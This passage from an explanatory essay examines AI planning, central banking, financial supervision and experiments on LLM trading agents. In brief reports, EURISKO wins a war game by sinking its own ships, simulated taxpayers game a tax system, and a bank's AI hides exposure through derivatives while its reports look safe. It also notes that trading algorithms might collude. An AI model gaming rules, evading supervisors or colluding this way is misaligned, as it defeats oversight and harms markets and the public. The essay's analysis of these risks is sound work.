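Those are big improvements, but the software had an advantage over the Fed because it was trained in a model of the economy estimated from the same twenty years on which it was then judged. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed for most of that time, had to set rates before the data existed. The sample also ends just before the financial crisis, so the result provides little evidence of how the software would handle an emergency.

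The simulation also assumes that households and firms behave the same way whatever rule the central bank adopts. To see how much this mattered, Hinterlang and Tänzer tried the linear rules in eleven other economic models of a kind used to represent people's expectations about policy. The linear rules generally kept the economy steadier than the standard formulas did, which is fairly reassuring about them, but the test did not include the flexible rules that produced the 43% figure.

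A linear rule is also a short formula that a committee could read, debate and overrule, so using one is very different from putting a machine in charge.

### Whether a central computer could know enough

Hayek's objection goes beyond the difficulty of collecting data. Some knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it but can't put it into words. A café manager may sense that her regulars would dislike a new menu but be unable to explain how she knows.

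Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that AI can turn much of this knowledge into data that a company can send elsewhere. Once, only a shopkeeper may have known that a customer liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now find such patterns in its sales records. AI also lets headquarters act on far more of this information than human managers could handle.

They use a model of a company to work out when headquarters should own and direct its branches. Central control is certain to be better when

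λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

In the model's example, a company has 100 branches, its headquarters can handle 25 at once, and a manager could earn 20% of the uncoordinated return without headquarters. For central control to be worthwhile, coordination has to multiply the return on a manager's effort by more than 4.8. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100 branches, a multiple just above 1.2 is enough. The drop is so steep partly because the model assumes that central control gives almost no benefit to branches beyond headquarters' capacity.

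Companies were using computers to manage individual shops well before LLMs. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. By 1991 Walmart's system was generating restocking orders for individual stores. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest firms' share of US retail rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Growing concentration is weaker evidence, since a company can also grow by buying its rivals or pressing its suppliers for discounts.

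Walmart, however, plans inside a market. It can see what other buyers pay for the same goods, and if it stocks the wrong ones, its customers can go to another shop. A planner for the whole economy would have no outside prices and no competitor to expose its mistakes. The success of planning within companies is therefore limited evidence that planning would work for a country.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a response to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb points out that knowledge can also move from the center outward. A café chain's headquarters has tacit knowledge of marketing and supply chains. If AI gave those skills to an independent café owner, she might not need to join the chain. Goldfarb also questions drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of a company.

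Some of the knowledge a planner needs does not exist yet. Reason's *Not Even Artificial Intelligence Can Make Central Planning Work* argues that people may not know how they would choose between two goods until they face the choice at real prices, and that nobody can know beforehand how customers will use a new invention. The article's description of chatbots as mere pattern matchers is badly out of date, but this argument does not depend on it. Parson suggests that Max could run small experiments, using favorable prices to encourage firms to offer unusual products and watching what sold. That could work for a new flavor of ice cream but seems less promising for a product that no firm has thought of, and Parson expects mostly small innovations from it.

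Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge will be hard to turn into data and that people may remain better at handling rare cases, but they expect both exceptions to shrink as AI improves. They worry more about politics, because companies that control a larger share of the economy can lobby more effectively, and can also influence public debate if they control the AI systems through which people get their information.

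### When people react to the planner

Fernández-Villaverde would still object even if the planner had unlimited computing power. He argues that people change their behavior, and what they report, once a planner starts acting on the information.

His point about behavior is the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. Patterns in past data depend on the policies in force when people made their choices, so they may no longer hold when a policy changes. An airline can learn from its sales records which frequent fliers will pay for business class and which will buy a cheaper seat and hope for a free upgrade. If it changes the upgrade rules, those travelers will reconsider, and the airline cannot tell from the old records how much their choices will change. The airline can at least test new rules occasionally, but a central bank cannot reasonably change interest rates as an experiment.

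Data on whole economies are also scarce. Fernández-Villaverde counts 292 quarters of reliable US output data between 1947 and 2019, while a complex neural network needs, as a rule of thumb, about ten million examples. To work with so little data, Hinterlang and Tänzer used small networks and had the software practice in a simulation, much as the program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero had the exact rules of chess, but Hinterlang and Tänzer had to estimate their simulation's rules from 80 quarters of data.

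The best reply to the Lucas critique is *The AI Economist* (2020), a project on tax policy whose simulated taxpayers can react. Software agents learn how to earn a living under whatever taxes they face while a simulated government learns which taxes to set, and each side keeps adapting to the other. The agents discovered ways to game the tax system, but the learned taxes still improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the alternatives, which included a prominent tax formula associated with the economist Emmanuel Saez. The learned taxes had higher top rates and larger subsidies for people on low incomes. A later version, *The AI Economist* (2021), also found the optimal tax in simple economies where economists already knew the answer.

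The first version also tested the taxes on people recruited online. The learned taxes and the Saez formula achieved a similar trade-off between equality and productivity, though the learned taxes did better on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to the poor. The 16% advantage did not carry over to people, which supports the Lucas critique. But the learned taxes did about as well as an established formula among people whose behavior nobody had simulated, so machine-made policy does not necessarily fail as soon as people can react to it.

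Fernández-Villaverde illustrates the problem of false reports with his own department at the University of Pennsylvania, which assigns about 32 professors to courses each year. The calculation takes a couple of hours with a spreadsheet. But a professor who would not much mind teaching a large new course has no reason to admit it, because he would get more work for the same pay. If the department asked each professor to name a price for each course, someone who knew that his colleagues hated large classes could ask for more than he needed. A better algorithm would not solve this problem, because it would still be fitting the timetable to false preferences.

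Economists can sometimes design rules that give people good reason to be honest. Fernández-Villaverde accepts that such rules might exist for his department, but doubts that they would work for anything much bigger. Parson would rely less on asking people, and have Max use sensors, company accounts and penalties for lying, but he admits that this might not be enough. His approach would probably work better for taxing pollution than for taxing managers who make their employees unhappy. A sensor can measure a factory's smoke whether or not the owner is honest, but to measure unhappiness Max would have to rely largely on the word of people who stood to gain or lose from the answer.

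### What firms and central banks do now

The modest version is much closer to current practice. Barr's list of how the Fed uses AI does not include setting interest rates. Bowman (2026), in *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, describes a consultation on how to adopt AI responsibly, run by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators across countries. The consultation is about improving existing institutions, not replacing markets.

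The closest thing to Max is the planning that large companies already do. Parson points out that these companies use algorithms to direct huge operations for private profit, whereas he imagines Max working for everyone's welfare. Success at making a profit does not guarantee success at improving welfare, because software that becomes very good at maximizing profit may learn to keep prices high. Barr also warns that trading algorithms could manipulate the market or collude without any explicit agreement.

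## The case for using algorithms only where the problem is closed

A bank can use software to check whether its traders have exceeded their limits, and it can also let software decide whether to sell everything during a market panic. People who take the middle position decide task by task what to delegate. They would automate the limit checks but leave the decision to sell to a person, even if one model could do both.

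Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, made this distinction for financial supervision in a 2017 column on the economics site VoxEU. Microprudential supervisors watch individual firms, checking for example that each bank has enough capital. Danielsson thinks AI suits this work and risk management inside a bank because the rules are written down, the goals are precise and banks record nearly everything they do. A supervisor could turn its rulebook into code, and its software and the banks' could then query each other to check compliance.

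Macroprudential supervisors try to keep the whole financial system from failing. Danielsson thinks AI could do harm in this role because it would concentrate on the risks it can measure, and traders could learn what it monitors and take their risks elsewhere. He expects markets to become calmer from day to day but the danger of a systemic crisis to grow.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, rate a range of official tasks between these extremes. Fraud checks have ample data and clear goals, and mistakes have small consequences. The failure of a small bank offers less data, but the goal is still clear. In a global crisis there may be no relevant data, the goals conflict, several governments are involved and mistakes are very costly. A typical developed country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43.

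### Why mortgage models failed before 2008

Subprime mortgages, the loans to riskier borrowers at the center of the 2008 crisis, illustrate the theory behind this division.

A lender in 2000 could not tell whether a particular borrower would default, but records of thousands of similar borrowers showed roughly how many would. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases like this, where the spread of outcomes across a group is known even though the outcome of any one case is not. Insurers can cover houses against fire for the same reason. Knight kept the word "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that there is no group to compare them with, and gave the example of a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory.

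The danger in 2007 was one of uncertainty, because nobody had records of mortgages failing together after banks had bundled them into securities and promised to support those securities with cash. The size of the potential losses was a poor guide to that danger. Danielsson points out that the stock market can lose $200 billion in a day with minimal effect, while smaller potential losses on subprime mortgages crippled the financial system.

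In *Psychological AI*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2023) applies Knight's distinction to software, arguing that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data. When conditions change, more old data can make a forecast worse. A more elaborate mortgage model fitted to years of rising house prices would have captured more precisely how borrowers behave when prices rise, but not when they fall.

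His main evidence comes from Google Flu Trends, which used internet searches to predict visits to the doctor for flu. Google's engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries, and the system underestimated visits for months after swine flu arrived in 2009. They increased the number of variables to about 160, and the system then overestimated visits in 100 of 108 weeks. Between 2007 and 2015 its average error was 20%, compared with 9% for a rule that simply repeated the most recent week's figure.

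The evidence shows only that simple methods sometimes match or beat complex ones. The flu result shows that one old, complicated system was bad. Gigerenzer also reports a test of other methods in which the simple rule was competitive for forecasts one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network did best at three or four. In finance, *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014) found that simple methods can sometimes beat complex ones at calculating how much capital banks need, especially when data are limited.

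*Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) argued that a model can forecast well and still be no use for judging a new policy. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, is the one Fernández-Villaverde uses against AI planners, and it also explains why the models misjudged even individual borrowers.

Mortgage lenders changed their behavior when investors began to buy mortgages based on a few reported numbers, such as credit scores. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examines subprime loans issued between 1997 and 2006. As lenders sold more of their loans, they had less reason to find out what investors would never see, such as whether the borrower's job was secure.

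Suppose that, among applicants with the same credit score, 4% of those with secure jobs default and 16% of those with insecure jobs do. A loan officer who asks about jobs makes 90% of her loans to applicants with secure jobs, so 5.2% of her loans default. A model fitted to these loans predicts a 5.2% default rate for this credit score. Then her bank starts selling its loans, she stops asking about jobs, and the share of her borrowers with insecure jobs rises to half. The default rate rises to 10%, but the model still predicts 5.2%. Rajan and colleagues found this pattern in real data. A model fitted when lenders sold few loans later underpredicted defaults, particularly among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most.

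### A five-part test

Danielsson and Uthemann judge official tasks by six criteria: data, changing rules, clarity of goals, who has authority, who is responsible and how bad a mistake would be. Authority and responsibility matter most inside a government agency. For tasks in the wider economy, a simpler test draws on the same ideas and adds Lucas's point about reactions. A task is closed to the extent that it has:

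1. **Fixed rules**, so that last year's data still describe this year's task.
2. **An agreed goal**, so that the people affected would score a result the same way.
3. **Frequent feedback**, so that mistakes come to light soon and often.
4. **Surroundings that do not react**, so that the decisions do not change the behavior they depend on.
5. **Reversible errors**, so that someone can put a mistake right.

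| Task | Fixed rules | Agreed goal | Frequent feedback | No reaction | Reversible errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only legal moves | Yes |
| Reading a scan | Mostly | Yes | Often slow | Yes | Not always |
| Screening card fraud | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Granting loans | Partly | Partly | Slow | No | Only in small numbers |
| Setting interest rates | Partly | No | Slow and rare | No | No |

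Chess is clearly a closed problem. The opponent can respond only with legal moves, so software can practice against any reply it will face. Trading is not closed in this way, because a rival trader can do things that nobody has thought of.

**Reading a scan** falls short on feedback and reversibility. A missed tumor may be found a year later at a different hospital, when treatment can no longer help. The task can also change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* (2025) separates structured tasks, which have one best answer, from those where the answer depends on personal preferences. Detecting a tumor on a scan is a structured task, but deciding whether to remove it from a frail 85-year-old depends on the patient's preferences.

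A task can fail one part of the test and still suit an algorithm if the other parts make up for it. Card fraud fails the reaction part, because thieves change their methods when a bank starts blocking them. But Danielsson and Uthemann put fraud checks among the tasks that suit AI best. Feedback is quick and the bank can refund its mistakes, so the losses stay small.

Loans are harder because a mortgage can take years to go bad, and the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The bank can absorb one bad loan, but it may make ten thousand on the same mistaken assumption before the first borrower defaults. A sensible division would let software handle routine applications while people set the lending standards and watch for changes in who is applying.

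**Interest rates** fail every part to some degree. Legislators can change a central bank's mandate, people disagree about how much unemployment to accept in return for lower inflation, and a firm that closes in a recession may never reopen. Reactions are the best-studied problem. In a simplified version of Lucas's model,

output = trend + b × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5% relative to trend. If people expect 2% inflation and it turns out to be 4%, output is 1% above trend, and software trained on such years would learn that inflation raises output. But if the central bank aims for 4% every year, people come to expect it, and output returns to trend while inflation stays at 4%.

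Lucas argued that economists have some hope of predicting people's responses when a policy follows a stable rule that the public understands. That argument favors the short linear formula learned by Hinterlang and Tänzer's software over a neural network whose decisions no household could anticipate.

### What better models can change

Critics of the middle position argue that its boundary will keep moving. Danielsson wrote in 2017 that AI could not reason about outcomes it had not seen, but current models routinely do, so that part of his case is out of date. Knight himself considered the difference between risk and uncertainty a matter of degree, since nothing is entirely unlike everything else.

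Danielsson and Uthemann accept part of this objection. Drawing on the economist Christopher Sims, they argue that a model can learn how people react to policy if its data include enough past policy changes. Governments have tried many policies, so AI should be able to answer questions that older statistical models could not, though it would still struggle with untried policies.

Defenders reply that some of the difficulty lies in the task, so a better model would not remove it. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) gives as its main example that nobody can know how future politicians and bank chiefs will act under severe stress. A better model also cannot settle how much unemployment a country should accept. The point about goals is strong, but the point about forecasting is weaker because people lack the same information, so it gives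 no reason to prefer their forecasts.

### When everyone automates the same task

A task that is closed when the first firm automates it can become open once all its rivals do the same. Danielsson now makes a version of this objection himself, arguing that the fixed rulebook that makes supervision of individual banks easy to automate also gives the banks' own AI an unusually good target to optimize against.

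A program called EURISKO showed the problem in a naval war game in the 1980s. It won by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could maneuver. The organizers changed the rules after each of its three victories, and finally told its creator that he and his program were not welcome.

A bank's AI could get around a limit on borrowing in a similar way. It might use derivatives, contracts whose value depends on another asset, to take on the same exposure in a form the rule treats differently. The bank would be obeying the law and its reports would look safe. If other banks used similar AI, they might all hide the same exposure, and the supervisor would discover it only when they all lost money at once. This undermines the claim in Danielsson's 2017 column that controlling each small part of the problem is equivalent to controlling the whole.

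Defenders have practical answers. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that supervisors use different models from the banks and keep some details of their tests vague, so that banks cannot tune their systems to pass. Supervisors could also reassess a task as more firms automate it. But whether a task counts as closed would then depend on what every other firm was doing, which no single bank can see. Somebody would have to watch the whole industry, which is itself an open problem.

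### How well people handle uncertainty

Reserving open decisions for people makes sense only if people are reasonably good at them, but Knight described human reactions to uncertainty as erratic. He thought most people had far too much faith in their own luck, especially when the outcome depended on their own judgment.

Danielsson's 2017 column acknowledges that people also miss uncertainty, but argues that they miss it less often than AI does because they can combine experience, history and theory. It offers no data comparing people with AI, and today's models can also draw on history and theory.

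The better evidence comes from crises that people resolved with new ideas. Danielsson and Uthemann credit Sweden's central bank with inventing the "good bank-bad bank" method in 1992, which separates a failing bank's sound assets from its bad ones. They add that officials, bankers and ministers meeting in an emergency share confidential information that no database contains. But these examples are successes chosen in hindsight, and a fair comparison would include failed rescues.

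A better argument for human control is legitimacy. A bank rescue can move huge sums from taxpayers to creditors, or require a government to set aside existing law, and only political leaders have the standing to do either. This would be true even if AI made better forecasts than any minister, although the minister could still use the forecasts.

### Whether the line would hold

The middle position also assumes that people can stop delegating when they reach an open task. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt this, and describe an AI version of the Peter principle, the idea that organizations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do. A bank gives AI a simple task, sees it succeed, and hands it harder ones until it fails. Any bank that held back would lose business to its competitors. Limiting AI to advice might not help much, because an official shown one sensible option and one disastrous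 one has little left to decide.

Danielsson and Uthemann recommend automation even in a crisis, the most open case. In their game-theoretic model (2024), the likelihood of a crisis depends directly on how effectively the authorities engage with AI. If the banks' systems predict that official help will arrive too late, a run becomes more likely. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore propose that central banks commit in advance to lend automatically when market indicators reach set levels.

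A defender of the middle position can accept that proposal. People would choose the trigger levels and the required collateral in calm times, and the software would only apply a simple rule known to everyone. But Danielsson and Uthemann think central banks will probably also need AI that chooses its interventions strategically. That would let a machine make an open decision when people had the least time to check it. Anyone who wants to confine algorithms to closed problems must either reject this second proposal or accept that speed sometimes matters more than whether the problem is closed.

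## Whether AI systems make the same mistakes at the same time

The argument that shared algorithms make the economy fragile depends on AI systems making the same mistakes at the same time. Optimists assume that software will resist the panics people fall into. Experiments partly support both views, because traders can arrive at the same mistake in several ways.

Suppose forty-one pension funds all sell shares in a sound company on the same morning. They may have herded, with some selling because others did. They may have made correlated errors by misreading the company's accounts in the same way. Or they may have received the same false input, such as a fabricated report that the company's main factory had burned down, and reacted as a careful investor would. A fund that never herds could still sell for either of the other two reasons.

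### Whether AI traders copy one another

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave LLMs a trading game that two economists had used to study herding among 32 finance professionals in London.

The game has one asset, which is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal about its value that is right 70% of the time. Eight traders take turns, everyone sees the earlier trades, and a computer raises the price after each purchase and lowers it after each sale. The traders state in advance what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. Anyone who would make the same trade either way is ignoring their own signal.

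In one version, the price adjusts fully to each trade, and the best strategy is always to follow the signal. In the other, the computer sets prices as if there is probably no news about the asset, so the price moves slowly and copying earlier traders can be profitable.

| Decision | People, full adjustment | LLMs, full adjustment | People, slow adjustment | LLMs, slow adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
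| Follow the signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, sit out on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Make the same trade either way | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Refuse to trade either way | 12% | under 1% | 17% | 0% |
| Trade against the signal | 3% | 0% | under 1% | 0% |

The LLM figures are averages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. Economists use "cascade" for decisions that ignore a trader's own signal. Hansen and Lee put cascades at 0–9% of the LLMs' decisions and around 20% of people's. That comparison leaves out refusals to trade, and counting them would raise the human total to roughly 30% in both versions. The LLMs never herded, since all their cascades went against the majority.

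Part of the reason was that the LLMs often mistakenly ignored earlier trades when valuing the asset. For example, with full adjustment, the price is 84 after two purchases. Those purchases suggest that two other traders had good signals, so a trader with a good signal should value the asset at 93 and buy, while one with a bad signal should value it at 70 and sell. Without the earlier trades, the values are 70 and 30, both below the price, so an agent would sell even after a good signal. The models' written reasoning contained this mistake in nearly two-thirds of decisions.

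The same shortcut made the LLMs miss profitable chances to copy. When the price adjusts slowly, it is only about 58 after two purchases. A trader with a bad signal who took those purchases into account would still value the asset at about 69, and so should buy. The LLMs never copied in this version, although copying was the best choice in 37% of their decisions.

Hansen and Lee then tried different instructions. Telling the models to act as professional traders who maximize their firm's profits made little difference. But with slow adjustment, telling them exactly when copying would be profitable raised herding from zero to 47% of decisions and the average payoff from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A bank that trains its agents for profit could therefore end up teaching them to herd, although it could not tell them so precisely when copying would be profitable.

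In another variation, Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad news, and every copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet always traded the wrong way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four models, handled the change.

All four models are old. A current model would probably make better use of the information in other people's trades, but it might herd more, because copying is sometimes the smart choice in this game.

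### When agents can read one another's messages

A test with much newer models suggests that some of them do influence one another. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents $100,000 each in pretend money to trade at live US market prices for seven days in October 2026. Each group of ten agents ran on a single model, either Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some groups could read one another's posts or notes, and others worked in isolation.

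Fayaz and colleagues measured how much the holdings of two agents overlapped, excluding a fund that tracks the whole US market. The overlap averaged 14% in DeepSeek's isolated group and 30–40% in its communicating groups. For Grok, it was 8% in isolation and 20–44% in the groups with message boards. Opus showed no consistent difference, and the GPT agents kept most of their money in the market fund.

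Agents that hold the same shares may have copied one another or may have read the same news. To separate these explanations, Fayaz and colleagues used the order in which the agents started work each morning. This order changed from day to day for reasons unrelated to the agents' trading, and it determined whether an agent saw a groupmate's latest post. Agents that saw the post were about 7 percentage points more likely to reuse a phrase from it. The estimated effect on that morning's trades was only 2.4 points, well within the margin of error.

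Agents seem to have influenced each other's decisions more slowly. One Opus agent proposed halving a holding of chip shares if they lagged the market by more than 2% during the day while other sectors surged. Five agents in its group restated the rule within 80 minutes, but rules like this took one to four trading days to reach nearly everyone in a group. Some notes had the opposite effect, leading several Grok agents to avoid shares their peers already held.

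All 50 Opus agents in the experiment bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, including the ten that had no contact with the others. Five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second. A regulator who saw only the trades might have concluded that these agents were copying one another, or even colluding.

The experiment had only one group for each combination of model and communication method, so differences between groups could partly reflect chance. The agents also delegated research to assistants that ran on the same models in every group, which may have made their choices more alike. Pretend orders do not move prices, so the experiment could not test whether the agents' joint purchases would have started a bubble.

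### Mistakes that different models share

Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own random signal, so agents that followed their signals were bound to differ. Agents in real markets mostly read the same news. If they also interpret it the same way, they can all follow their own judgment and still make the same trade.

Ross and colleagues looked for this similarity in the experiment that produced the correlation of 0.48. Their scenarios varied the gap between price and true value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. They asked each of the seven models about each scenario five times and averaged its answers. Then they compared the part of these averages that the price gap could not explain across all 21 pairs of models.

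Pairs of models with higher average scores on general tests of ability were more alike. Average score and whether the two models came from the same company together accounted for roughly half of the variation in similarity, but sharing a company made no significant difference.

The finding about companies is weak evidence because few of the models tested shared a company. They came from four companies, with no more than two from each, so only about three of the 21 pairs could have been from the same one. A test with so few same-company pairs could easily miss a real effect. Single decisions by these models are probably less correlated than 0.48 implies, because averaging five answers removes some of each model's randomness.

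*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger tests outside finance. One compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made the same errors slightly more often, but accurate models also tended to share errors when they came from different companies.

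Researchers have since found that language models also share errors when they forecast events (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 2026), make rough numerical estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, 2026), judge other models' answers (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026), and answer legal questions (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026).

| Task | Source | How similar the errors were | Comparison |
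|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Kim and colleagues | Same wrong answer 60% of the time | 33% by chance |
| Forecasts | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Correlation of 0.77 between three older models | 0.1–0.3 is typical among human forecasters |
| Rough estimates | *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Correlation of 0.64–0.67 after limiting the effect of extreme cases | 0 if unrelated |
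| Judging answers | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies | 0.40 between Google's own models |
| Legal questions | *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Same wrong answer 87% of the time | A vote of 15 models scored 84%, and the best single model 90.5% |

These figures use different measures, so they cannot be ranked against each other. But correlated errors are common, and buying models from several companies only partly protects against them.

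One cause of shared errors seems to be training models to give answers that people prefer. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared otherwise matched models with and without this training and found that it raised the correlation of their errors by 0.24 to 0.46. Ten agents with this training had a correlation of 0.70 and were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Mixing different models cut the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40, at which ten agents would be worth about 2.2 by the same calculation.

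Some of the similarity has a less worrying explanation. Strong models answer the easy questions correctly, so their errors are concentrated on hard or misleading questions, where one wrong answer may look especially plausible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear wrong together, though *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* checked for this and found it explained little.

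Shared error can also fall as correlation rises if each model's own errors shrink, because the floor on a large group's error is the correlation multiplied by the variance of those errors. Suppose a new generation of models raises the correlation from 0.4 to 0.6 but halves the variance from 1 to 0.5. The shared error falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Ross and colleagues recognize that either effect could be larger. Their title says that better models *can* create riskier systems, and the 64 scenarios do not establish that they usually do.

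Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simulated job market. Twenty employers each used an LLM to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If their choices had been independent, fewer than 1% of applicants would have received no interviews. Even when the employers picked different models at random, about 20% received none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. But when the simulation covered hiring as well, employers did best with the latest models, which were more correlated but also more accurate. Applicants who received offers were also more likely to get a job they wanted when every employer used the same model, because the same people received many offers and could choose among them.

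An average correlation can also hide the cases that matter most for systemic risk, when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while a standard calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. If trading decisions follow the same pattern, a regulator who relied on these correlations would underestimate the chance that all the models fail together.

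### When every trader reads the same false story

Ross and colleagues found that agreement can help in a simulated market with one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They started with traders who bought and sold at random and gradually replaced them with LLM agents, which saw a noisy estimate of the true value. Each increase in the share of LLMs brought the price closer to the true value. When only LLMs were trading, the average gap between the two was 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model.

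Every round then included eight comments, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. Prices became less accurate as the number of LLMs increased. In a market with only LLMs, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders.

When the true value rose, the agents should have bought, but the comments made the asset look overpriced, so many sold. The share of orders that pushed the price towards its true value was 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With ordinary, mixed commentary, it was 100% for all three. Sonnet was the most capable of the three and did worst, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

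This was a severe test. Real investors rarely hear eight opinions with no dissent, and the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the result partly measures how well the models follow instructions. However, Wang and Saxena (2026) found in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that three newer models each sold their entire holding after a single fake headline, and that a few hundred agents behaving this way crashed a simulated market.

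An agent that checked an independent source before selling might avoid the mistake, even if it ran on the same model as the others. Human investors fall for hoaxes too, and neither experiment measured how people would react to the same information.

### Why one design runs from a fund and another splits

Danielsson's account of a bank run left open why similar systems would all sell when they could just as easily all stay. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, found a reason that applies to a simple kind of learning software.

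They simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom can take their money out early. An investor who leaves receives 1. The fund has to sell 1.25 of assets for every 1 it pays out, because it is selling in a hurry, so each withdrawal hurts those who remain. If W investors leave, each one who stays receives

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ is a number up to 1 that measures how well the fund's investments are doing. With θ at 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody leaves but only 0.79 if the other 29 do. An investor should therefore stay if she expects the others to stay and leave if she expects them to leave. The same is true for any θ between 0.5 and about 0.76. Below that range everyone should leave, and above it everyone should stay.

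Anand and colleagues tested two designs. The first was Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. The software does not know the formula. It keeps a score for leaving and a score for staying at each level of θ, usually picks the action with the higher score, and occasionally tries one at random. After each round it updates the score of the action it took:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × payoff received

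Each training run lasted 500,000 rounds, and the software experimented less and less as the run went on.

The second design was an LLM, DeepSeek's R1. Anand and colleagues described the game in a prompt and sent the prompt separately for each of the 30 investors. The model had no practice rounds and had to reason its way to an answer.

In the basic game, the Q-learning investors all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. The LLM investors made different choices from one another whenever the right choice depended on what the others did, even though they were copies of one model with identical prompts. Some stayed because they reasoned that everyone would settle on the best joint outcome, while others left to prepare for the worst case. When Anand and colleagues gave each LLM investor a slightly different private estimate of θ, all of them reasoned that others would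 leave below some cutoff, and their behavior closely matched economic theory.

The designs also behaved differently when the fund could go bust. In this version, θ is the probability that the investments pay off, and investors who stay receive nothing if the investments fail. The average payoff is the same as before, so investors who care only about the average should not change their behavior. The LLM investors barely changed theirs, but the Q-learning investors left far too often, even when staying was the better choice regardless of what the others did.

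Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove" effect, named after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody is leaving. Staying pays 2 in four rounds out of five and nothing in the other, for an average of 1.6. If an investor's score for staying starts at this average, each failure multiplies it by 0.9, so five failures in a row reduce it to 0.94. That is below the score of 1 for leaving, so the investor leaves. The probability of five failures in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but a long training run gives such streaks many chances to occur.

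The mistake then persists, because an investor who leaves no longer sees how well staying would have paid, and the random experiments that could correct the score become rarer. The investors also learn the same lesson, because everyone who stayed loses money when the fund fails, and each investor who leaves lowers the payoff for the rest.

The bias shrank considerably when Anand and colleagues let investors recover 0.75 after a failure and kept the average payoff the same. Slower learning only delayed the bias. It therefore comes largely from learning by experience when losses are rare but severe, as they are in much of finance.

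The two designs fail differently because they rely on different information. Q-learning relies on the payoffs it receives, so a shared run of bad luck can lead every investor to exit. An LLM can calculate the average payoff from a description, but it has to guess what the other investors will do, and small differences between runs can change that guess.

Copies of the same model can make different decisions even when their instructions are identical. Thirty copies of R1 gave different answers to a question with two defensible answers, though fifty Opus agents gave the same answer about TSMC.

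We cannot conclude from the experiment which design is safer in real markets. Real trading systems are much more sophisticated than this version of Q-learning, R1 is an old model, and each simulated fund contained only one kind of investor. The results also depended on the prompt's wording, with fewer LLM investors leaving when it did not mention a fund.

### Shared opinions and shared selling rules

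Even strongly correlated opinions may not cause a market-wide crash. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated millions of clients who get investment advice from AI agents built on a few models. Their opinions behaved like those of only about two independent investors. This crowded clients into the same shares but did not worsen market-wide selling, because preferring one share to another mostly moves money between the two.

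In Kohli's simulation, automatic safety rules caused the market-wide selling. Some agents cut a client's holdings when prices became more volatile, and others halved them after a loss of more than 15%. These rules reacted to the same price falls at the same time. The largest bouts of selling were 1.5 to 1.9 times as severe as under an older kind of automated adviser with identical opinions that reviewed each client only about once a month.

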